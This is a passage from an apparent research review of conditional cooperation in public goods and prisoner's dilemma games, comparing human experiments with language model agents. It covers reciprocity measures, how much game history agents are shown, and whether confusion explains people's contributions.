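*Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments* (Bigoni and Suetens, 2012) likewise found that people contributed less when they received feedback on earnings than when they received feedback on contributions. In some conditions, participants could choose which extra information to see. Those with a high propensity to contribute were more likely to look up individual contributions, and they imitated the highest contributor more often. A list of contributions can therefore support cooperation by giving generous people an example to follow. But if people choose what to look at, the example may mostly reach those who already contribute.

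The comparison with group totals is less clear. An earlier version of the paper, *Ignorance is not always Bliss*, reports that contributions fell more slowly when players saw individual contributions and earnings as well as aggregate information. This is compatible with the later result, because individual information may help overall even if earnings help less than contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin found a faster decline when they added a player's own earnings, but they never showed players each other's earnings.

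Identifying contributors differs from showing contributions anonymously because players know that others can recognise them. In *Public Goods Experiments without Confidentiality*, Andreoni and Petrie (2004) varied whether group members saw each other's photographs and whether they saw individual contributions. Contributions were highest when players saw both and could match amounts to faces. This suggests that making contributions visible helps partly because players know they can be identified. An anonymous list can show players how others behave, but it gives them little reason to worry about their own reputation.

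### People who match a computer

The strategy method relies on people understanding what they give up. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) questioned this by having people play with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution and cannot be treated unfairly, so a person who cares about others has no reason to match it. Participants still fell into the same types as when they played with people, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

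The 2016 result came from a small sample. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* extended it to 845 people, each of whom filled in one table for human partners and one for computers. The instructions explained that each computer would choose its contribution at random and that only the participant would earn money from the game. Participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were playing with computers.

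| With people | With computers | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| conditional cooperator | conditional cooperator | 65% |
| conditional cooperator | free rider | 7% |
| free rider | free rider | 9% |
| any other combination | | 19% |

Only the 7% in the second row behaved as we would expect from someone who understands the game and cares about fairness to people. This test is strict, because someone who gave computers much less than people, but more than nothing, would fail it. But even on average, people entered only slightly more tokens for human partners (6.8) than for computers (6.0).

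The table's format may encourage some of this matching, because a separate box for each level of contribution can lead participants to think their answers should differ. But empty boxes don't fully explain the effect. In one condition, every box already contained a 0, so participants could earn the most by changing nothing, yet 70% of the 64 participants changed at least some entries to give money to computers, and 58% did so conditionally.

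Burton-Chellew and Guérin found similar behaviour in single decisions. Before playing with people, 82% of their participants contributed something in a game with computers that chose at random, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. After the nine rounds with people, the average contribution with computers fell to between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback participants had received. It fell most among those who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with people cannot easily explain why participants gave less to computers.

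They also asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should base the contribution on what the others give. The correct answer is no, because a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its giver regardless of what the others do. Only 25% answered correctly. If people wrongly believe that contributing is profitable when others contribute, a selfish person will fill in the same table as a conditional cooperator who cares about fairness.

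Asked about their motives, 54% of respondents said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves. Another 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, 12% wanted to help the group even at their own expense, and 6% wanted to earn more than others. These answers fit poorly with the view that most people contribute out of fairness, although people may not describe their motives accurately after a game.

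Burton-Chellew and West found similar evidence in a broader comparison, *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. They tested how well each explanation predicted the rate at which contributions fell in 237 published public goods games, and learning from earnings predicted it best.

### Replies to the confusion objection

If confusion produces conditional cooperation, explaining the game clearly should reduce it. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) tested this with 93 students in groups of three. About half received an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do, that full contributions maximise the group's income, and that anyone who gives more than the others earns less than they do.

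The explanation made no significant difference. Conditional cooperators made up 67% of those who received it and 60% of those who did not. Over ten rounds of repeated play, those who received the explanation contributed an average of 7.5 points out of 20, and those who did not contributed 9.1. Not having been told that contributing costs them money is therefore unlikely to be the only reason people contribute.

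This evidence is limited because the observed difference in repeated play was 1.7 points, and without statistical adjustments the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. The explanation may also have failed to reduce confusion. Students who received it answered 81% of the control questions correctly, while the other students answered 75% correctly, and this difference was also not significant.

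Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training before they played with people or computers. The distribution of types differed significantly between human and computer partners, and participants contributed more when playing with humans. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial, and suggest that people who contribute when playing with computers may mainly be following social norms.

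*Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) disputes that the training worked. Wang and colleagues had told participants how much the others contributed and asked which contribution would then earn the most. At most 4% got this wrong. But in one of the two experiments, 74% gave the wrong answer when asked whether the best contribution depends on what others give. Someone can answer the first question correctly and still believe, for example, that contributing will make others contribute in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment with 2,042 people, where about 40% misunderstood the game after passing a quiz and the confused participants differed in type from the rest.

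Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so their results cannot show that the extra training reduced confusion. They also point out that the amount of confusion changes substantially when the same game is worded as taking from a common pot instead of giving to one. In their reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

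Some other results are hard to explain by learning. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an experiment by Andreoni in which cooperation recovered when the game restarted. People who had simply learned that contributing does not pay would have no reason to start contributing again. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one that gave players very limited information, and found that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

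Researchers also disagree about whether people's tables change with experience. Fischbacher and Gächter had participants fill in the table before the ten rounds in half of the sessions and afterwards in the other half, and found no significant difference. Burton-Chellew and Guérin point to later work by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral in which conditional cooperation weakened with experience. This would be expected if people were learning, but they may also become less willing to cooperate after others have let them down.

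Confusion probably accounts for a substantial part of the matching in these experiments, but not all of it. How much is uncertain because the usual tests of understanding produce very different estimates. This uncertainty matters less for studying the effects of visibility, because a person who matches by mistake still responds to a display of what others contribute. However, that person may stop matching once the display includes earnings, while someone who understands and accepts the cost has less reason to stop.

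The same caution applies when an experimenter gives a contribution table to a language model. Rising entries show that the model's answers depend on the average in the prompt, but not that the model understands the payoffs. Researchers can check this by changing the payoffs or replacing the other players with partners that cannot benefit.

### Reputation when partners change

In a donor game, unlike in most of the public goods games above, players can use a record of others' past actions to reward cooperators without also rewarding free riders.

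Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans*, tested whether people use a record of others' past giving when deciding whom to help. Participants could repeatedly give money to another player, who received more than the donor paid. They knew that the recipient could never return the favour directly. Donors could see whether the recipient had given to others in earlier rounds, and they gave more often to recipients who had been generous. Image scoring predicts this pattern, and direct reciprocity cannot explain it.

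The result left open whether people excuse someone for refusing a free rider, as they would under a standing rule but not under image scoring. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Cooperation through Indirect Reciprocity* by including a player who always refused to give. Other players had good reason to refuse that player, and the experimenters observed how people later treated those who did. Behaviour fitted image scoring better than the standing rule. People apparently did not fully excuse justified refusals, perhaps because remembering who had refused whom is demanding.

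People may judge refusals better when they can see the context directly. *Cooperation among Strangers with Limited Information about Reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) compared three conditions, in which donors saw nothing about the recipient's past, only the recipient's last action, or both that action and what the recipient's previous partner had done before it.

Even with no information, some people helped, though they helped less when it cost more. Showing the recipient's last action increased cooperation when the cost was high. Adding information about the previous partner increased it further at both high and low costs. These results are compatible with those of Milinski and colleagues if people can use higher-order information when it is short and shown to them directly, but often fail to work it out from a longer history.

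A good reputation in a donor game can also support cooperation in a public goods game. In the five-player example from the introduction, a free rider gains 5 points by keeping everything. If free riding would lead someone to refuse the player a later gift worth more than 5 points, even a selfish player does better by contributing. The other players can punish the free rider by refusing gifts instead of withholding their own contributions, so conditional cooperators need not lower contributions across the whole group.

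In *Reputation Helps Solve the 'Tragedy of the Commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) had groups of six alternate between rounds of a public goods game and rounds in which players could help one another individually. Contributions to the public good stayed high while the rounds alternated, but quickly fell to zero when players expected no more rounds of individual help.

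## Do language model agents respond to what others did?

Most language model agents change how they play when their partners do, but not always as reciprocity predicts. Some give less to generous partners, and one large model cooperated slightly less often after its partner had cooperated. It is also hard to tell when an agent is reciprocating, because an agent that copies patterns from its prompt or recognises a famous game can make the same moves as one that reciprocates.

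### Measuring a response

A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways. If we write the agent's own action first, CD means that the agent cooperated and its partner defected. Researchers can count how often the agent cooperates after each outcome. Suppose they find the following:

| Last round | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent cooperates next | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

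Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, use these four probabilities to separate the partner's influence from the agent's tendency to repeat itself. Reciprocity is the average chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, minus the average chance after the partner defected:

(0.9 + 0.4)/2 − (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3

Persistence compares the agent's own last actions in the same way:

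(0.9 + 0.6)/2 − (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5

This agent responds to its partner, but its own last action makes a bigger difference.

Comparing only CD with DC is misleading because the two outcomes differ in what the agent did as well as in what its partner did. The agent's cooperation rate after CD minus its rate after DC always equals persistence minus reciprocity. For the agent above, this gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it cooperates less often after DC, when its partner cooperated, than after CD, even though it reciprocates. Han and colleagues warn that researchers often mistake this gap for a measure of reciprocity.

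They also use a third measure, matching, which is the average chance of cooperating after both players chose the same action, minus the average chance after they chose different ones. Some simple strategies score as follows:

| Strategy | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a move that paid well, change one that paid badly) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
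| Grim trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always repeat own last move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always cooperate, or always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grim trigger responds drastically to a single defection, but it has as much persistence as reciprocity because it keeps defecting afterwards. High persistence therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores its partner.

### The agent's own moves and its partner's

Han and colleagues had five commercial models each play 2,000 ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, lists the penalty for each outcome and instructs the agent to minimise its total penalty. Agents see all earlier moves and penalties, and know when the game will end. Each agent receives a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. An appendix adds a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

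| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Persistence exceeded reciprocity in every model, though only narrowly in Claude Haiku. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had negative reciprocity, so they cooperated less often after their partner cooperated than after it defected.

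Some of the persistence may come from pooling games with different personas. Suppose a model ignores all earlier moves and cooperates 80% of the time under one persona and 10% under the other. An agent that cooperated in the last round then probably has the first persona, so it will probably cooperate again. Measured persistence would be about 0.5, even though no agent responded to earlier moves. Qwen3-235B's personas differed about this much. For most payoff sizes, it cooperated 68 percentage points more often when the prompt called it selfish than when the prompt called it cooperative. (Grok also cooperated more as "selfish" at every payoff size, and Han and colleagues could not establish why.) The problem is much smaller for Claude Haiku, whose personas differed by about 20 points.

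Combining results across languages and payoff sizes could also inflate reciprocity, because both copies in a game play under the same conditions, which may lead them to cooperate or defect together. Neither effect would make reciprocity negative, so the results for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are harder to dismiss.

Han and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test whether the size of the payoffs matters. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best replies and equilibria unchanged. Grok's cooperation rate still ranged from 27% to 91%, and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%. Grok's rate already varied by 76 percentage points in the first round, when it had no history to respond to. Cooperation rates can therefore differ greatly between experiments for reasons unrelated to what agents see of one another.

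### Playing against programmed partners

Programmed partners avoid the ambiguity of self-play because researchers know which rule the partner follows. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), three older models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) played against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. The models rarely defected first, and their cooperation did not rise steadily with the opponent's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected only occasionally.

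GPT-4 was much less forgiving. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that after the other player defected once, GPT-4 always defected, even if that player cooperated from then on. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports this finding. GPT-4 clearly responded to its partner, but its behavior resembled grim trigger, so one early mistake in a visible record could permanently end cooperation.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small models with open weights against partners that earlier researchers had used with people. An extortionate partner cooperates only sometimes after the agent cooperates, and never after it defects. A generous partner always cooperates after the agent cooperates, and sometimes after it defects. Each game lasted 30 rounds. Three of the five models were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

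| Model | Cooperation with generous minus extortionate partners | Drop in cooperation after CD compared with CC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen3-8B almost always stopped cooperating after its partner exploited it, while Llama cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. The drop in the last column equals reciprocity plus matching, so tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift would both score 1. The same calculation on Han and colleagues' figures gives −0.18 for Qwen3-235B, compared with 0.93 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The two experiments used different prompts and partners, but the difference in scores is a reason not to describe a whole model family as reciprocal.

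Jung and colleagues describe the weak response of Llama and Gemma as "passive compliance" that leaves them open to exploitation, but cooperating can be the best reply to an extortionate partner. Against the harsher of the two extortionate rules, an agent earns about 1.9 points a round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting. An agent that withdraws cooperation therefore gives up points, either to punish its partner or because it doesn't look ahead.

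Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests that it often failed to look ahead. In one example, it let p be the chance that its partner cooperates and calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points and defecting 4p + 1. This calculation always favors defecting, which is correct for a single round but ignores how the partner will respond later. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not produce the highest total score, the difference between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous ones. The same reminder had little effect on Llama. An agent can see its partner's whole history and still fail to sustain cooperation because it plans only one round ahead.

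Jung and colleagues also formed groups of five agents running on the same model and told two of them to keep cooperating and forgive occasional defections. The other three cooperated more than in groups without these instructions when the model was Qwen3-8B (by 14 percentage points) or DeepSeek (by 12). They cooperated less with Llama (by 12 points) and Gemma (by 9), free riding on the two cooperative agents.

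Models can show clearer conditional cooperation when they devise a whole strategy in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested strategies that models wrote when told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Claude 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated 99% of the time with each other and 30% with aggressive ones, compared with 100% and 3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and almost 100% and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, a model that can design such a strategy may not follow it when it chooses one move at a time.

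### Contributing to a shared target

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a group game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their savings with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

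When the risk of loss is zero, a contribution is lost and helps nobody. Even so, in groups of copies of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B contributed between 18 and 21 units, and Grok 4.20 contributed 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. As in the experiments where people gave money to computers, neither reciprocity nor concern for others can explain these contributions.

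The models also responded weakly to the size of the risk. When people played by the same rules in an earlier experiment, half the groups reached the target at a 90% risk of loss and none did at 10%. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked separately whether contributing or keeping would pay more on average, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Extreme caution might explain the contributions at low risk, but it cannot explain those at zero risk.

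The models responded more strongly to partners. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted players who always gave 0 or always gave 4. The table shows how many of its 40 units each model contributed and, in brackets, how many it gave after the outcome was certain.

| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
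| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

A conditional cooperator would give more to the generous group. Only Claude Haiku clearly did so, and it also had the highest reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-235B again did the opposite, giving the most when its partners gave nothing. These results are less likely to come from one unusual prompt because they were consistent across two very different games.

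GPT-5.6 Luna gave little to either group, and it gave the least when playing with the generous players, who reach the target in the sixth round without any help. In an ordinary public goods game, giving so little would be free riding at others' expense, but here extra units are wasted once the pool is full. A game with a target therefore tests conditional cooperation less directly than one in which every unit benefits the group.

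When partners gave fixed amounts, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while the level of risk (including its interaction with partner type) explained at most 5%. The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* therefore describes the models' response to risk better than their response to partners. Still, no model consistently played its best reply. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all of those games the best reply happened to be an equal share.

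In groups made up only of Qwen3-235B, agents usually gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. They reached the target in 2% of games, although repeating the previous move would have been enough every time. They skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, which suggests that they were responding to the round number rather than to what the others gave.

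### Repeating a human experiment with models

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with people. It recreated, with LLM agents, a large experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in networks. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

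In each round, a player chooses one action for all neighbours. A cooperator earns 7 points from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earns 10, and nobody earns anything from a neighbour who defects. Agents see their own last action and earnings, and each neighbour's last action and earnings (scaled to allow for different numbers of neighbours). The prompt calls the actions GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise. It also tells agents that their neighbours are humans, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note substantially changed behaviour.

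Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. As with people, its cooperation fell at first and then stabilised, and it reached similar levels in both networks. But because the researchers chose it for its similarity to the human averages, its failure to match individual behaviour is more informative than its group-level results.

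| Network | People: average cooperation (standard deviation across players) | Llama 4: average cooperation (standard deviation across players) |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, same neighbours | 37% (17 points) | 29% (7 points) |
| Lattice, neighbours change every round | 29% (21 points) | 24% (5 points) |
| Varied network, same neighbours | 41% (16 points) | 31% (15 points) |
| Varied network, neighbours change every round | 32% (21 points) | 36% (9 points) |

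People differed from one another much more than the agents did in three of the four conditions. The exception was the varied network with fixed neighbours, where agents had different numbers of neighbours and so saw different situations. Changing the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, did not make the agents vary as much as people on the lattice, and a second model, qwen3:32b, also varied too little. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found less variety in language models' strategies than in people's.

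This lack of variety affects how cooperation develops. Human groups contain several types of player, but if all the agents in a group use nearly the same rule, a visible run of defections may shift their behavior in the same direction at the same time.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then measured how the chance of cooperating depended on the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. Among people, the relationship was roughly linear, with one line for those who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected. Llama 4's responses were often steeper and not consistently linear. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, its chance of cooperating after a cooperative move differed from the human chance by 39 percentage points on average. The results were consistent over 20 repeated simulations.

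After defecting on the lattice, Llama 4 became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated. Win-stay, lose-shift could explain this, although the researchers did not test it. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns a lot and has a reason to keep defecting, while one surrounded by defectors earns nothing and has a reason to switch to cooperating. An agent could behave this way by looking only at its own earnings, without considering what its neighbours deserve.

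Replacing 20% of the agents with players who chose at random brought the responses after cooperation closer to human responses, but the downward slope after defection remained. A lack of noise therefore explains only part of the mismatch with humans.

Llama 4 also showed little of the persistence that Han and colleagues found in other models. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, its agents repeated their last action in 58% of rounds, while people did so in 64%. An agent that cooperated at random 29% of the time would repeat itself in about 59% of rounds. Agents saw only one past round in this experiment but the full history in Han and colleagues' games, so seeing a long list of its own moves may encourage an agent to repeat itself. The models and games also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

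Human-like averages can appear even where there is nothing to reciprocate. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez et al., 2025) tested models on 121 single-round games with different payoffs. Llama-3.1-8B's pattern of cooperation closely resembled people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium. Llama's answers looked almost random when the researchers asked only for a choice. The human-like pattern appeared after they guided its reasoning through several steps and used another model to filter out illogical answers.

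### Other explanations for the same moves

An agent that cooperates after its partner cooperates may be reciprocating. It may also be continuing a pattern in its prompt, playing a strategy it associates with a famous game, or following its prompt's instruction to earn the most points.

Copying is a plausible explanation because training teaches language models to continue text, and a list of identical moves is easy to continue. An agent will show persistence if it copies its own past moves and reciprocity if it copies its partner's. But copying doesn't explain why Llama 4 cooperated less among cooperators after defecting, why Qwen3-235B broke a nine-round pattern in the last round, or why Claude Haiku and Gemini stopped contributing once the outcome was certain.

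It is difficult to rule out that the agents recognise the prisoner's dilemma, because the game is so widely discussed. The main SODE prompt does not name the game, but it calls the actions C and D and uses the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Han and colleagues use neutral labels but keep the story about a criminal interrogation. The network experiment uses colours, which hide the game's name but not the structure of its payoffs.

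*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) presented the same games in different contexts and found that models cooperated more when the story was about sharing between friends. They may have recognised the game less easily, or thought that friends should cooperate. In Huynh and colleagues' game, removing the name and the moral language made little difference to most models' contributions, so the name alone probably did not cause them to contribute.

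The instruction to maximise points may matter more. SODE, the network experiment, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) and the memory experiments by Liu and colleagues all include such an instruction. An agent that follows it may return cooperation only because it expects to benefit later. If the agent defects, that doesn't show it would be selfish without the instruction.

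Huynh and colleagues tested such an instruction. At zero risk, with neutral wording and no stated goal, Claude Haiku contributed 18 units and Gemini 20. When the prompt added that only the player's own final cash mattered, they contributed 0.3 and 1.4 units, while Grok still gave 37. But at a 10% risk, Claude Haiku and Gemini still gave about 20 units, so stating the goal did not make them optimise carefully.

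A known last round also helps separate optimisers from copiers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, with random labels for the actions. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with about 10% to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

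Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change is consistent with optimising rather than simple copying. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that the model may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. The results also show why findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models about 70%.

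### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful experiment would hold the agent's own past moves fixed and randomly change only its partner's moves in the prompt. A difference in the agent's next action would then have to come from the partner's record. This avoids the problems of mixed personas and of two agents influencing each other, but it would not show *why* the record matters. Four further changes could do that:

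| Change to the prompt | Agent that reciprocates | Agent that copies the text | Agent that plays a textbook strategy | Agent that maximises its points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two action labels swap meanings | switches labels to keep cooperating | keeps using the old label | switches labels if it understands the swap | switches labels if cooperating still pays |
| A new partner replaces the old one, whose moves stay in the prompt | starts afresh | carries on as before | starts the strategy again | starts afresh |
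| A new story and unfamiliar payoffs present the same incentives | little change | little change | may change strategy | little change |
| The prompt says that the partner will cooperate whatever happens | keeps cooperating | keeps cooperating if the history is cooperative | depends on the strategy | defects |

Swapping the labels is especially useful for distinguishing reciprocity from pattern continuation. Suppose a partner has chosen A, the cooperative action, for ten rounds, and researchers then tell the agent in the prompt that B is now the cooperative action. An agent that reciprocates should choose B, while one that continues the visible pattern should choose A. Researchers would need to check separately that the agent understood the swap, since a confused agent might also choose A.

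A single agent may do several of these things at once, and the mix may change with the length of the history or the wording of the goal. Researchers therefore need to run these tests at each level of visibility they compare. Otherwise, a longer record might seem to strengthen reciprocity when it has only given the agent more text to copy.

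## Experiments that vary how much history agents see

Language model agents usually cooperate less when they see more past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu et al.) varied the history length in four games, using seven open-weight models in self-play. Each prompt listed the actions and points from up to 80 past rounds and stated a 99% chance of another round. Agents reasoned in writing before each choice. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting three times.

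Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a return of 0.5. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2, and the other receives the lower claim minus 2. Claiming 4 against a claim of 5 therefore earns 6. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but one of the two can get 20 by defecting while the other cooperates.

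### Cooperation rises, then falls

The table shows how often agents cooperated (in %) in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 36 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 75 | 50 | 23 | 4 |
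| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 51 | 47 | 33 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 38 | 40 | 39 | 35 |

Without any history, six of the seven models contributed to the public good in at most 11% of rounds. Seeing one or two past rounds was usually enough to raise cooperation sharply, as we would expect if agents need some record before they can reciprocate.

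In 18 of the 28 combinations, cooperation fell as agents saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 92.1% with 2 visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. Across the 18 combinations, the drop from 2 to 80 rounds averaged 42 percentage points but ranged from 3 to 85, so the label "memory curse" covers effects of very different sizes. Cooperation was highest with five or fewer visible rounds in 17 of the 18, including nine where it was highest with one.

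Liu and colleagues describe the other 10 combinations as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or above. This is only approximately true, and only when agents saw at least two past rounds. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, dipped to 90% in the trust game with ten visible rounds. More importantly, some of these agents never defected once they could see a past round. Their records contained no defections to retaliate against, so we don't know how they would have reacted to one. Llama-3.3-70B looks immune in the public goods game, where it almost always contributed, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game.

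Results also varied much more between runs when the record was long. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points. One game near 100% and two near 0% would produce almost exactly these figures. Small differences early in a game may therefore determine how the rest of it goes.

Three runs are too few for results that vary this much. GPT-OSS-20B contributed 5% of the time with 80 visible rounds in the main public goods results, but 21% in a later comparison that seems to use the same setting. The models are also much weaker than today's best, and they played only against copies of themselves.

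### Replacing the record

Models might handle a prompt with 80 rounds of history badly simply because it is long. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows how often agents cooperated (in %) depending on how many of the 80 rounds were real. The last column shows the rate when the prompt contained two real rounds and no invented ones.

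| Model | All 80 real | 40 real | 20 real | 2 real | Only 2 rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 11 | 25 | 84 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 13 | 18 | 36 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 32 | 54 | 97 | 51 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2 | 12 | 46 | 88 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 29 | 30 | 45 | 38 |

All five models cooperated more when 78 of the 80 rounds were invented, even though the record was just as long, so the length of the prompt can't explain the collapse. They also cooperated more than they did with a two-round record, so a long history can support cooperation if it shows agents cooperating.

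The results with 40 real rounds suggest that agents don't weigh all rounds equally. In each of these records, both agents cooperated in at least half the rounds, so an agent that matched the overall share would have cooperated at least half the time. Gemma and Llama-4-Scout cooperated only about 11% of the time. Either they gave recent rounds more weight, or a moderate number of defections was enough to make them defect.

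In the traveller's dilemma, the researchers compared invented histories of pure cooperation with ones that mixed cooperation and defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after the cooperative history and 3% after the mixed one. Mistral's rate fell from 52% to 29%, while Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout stayed near 100% in both cases.

These experiments show that the content of the record affects how much agents cooperate, but they do not show that the agents reciprocate. The invented rounds changed the agent's own past moves as well as its partner's, so an agent that merely continued the pattern in its prompt would also have cooperated more.

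### Partners with unequal memories

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw 2 rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the longer record cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. However, player 1 always had the shorter record, and the two players face different payoffs in this game, so some of the gap may come from their roles.

The public goods game is a better test because all three players have the same incentives. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent saw 2 rounds of history and the other two saw 80, the first contributed 38% of the time and the others 5%. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral and 5 for Gemma, but about zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout.

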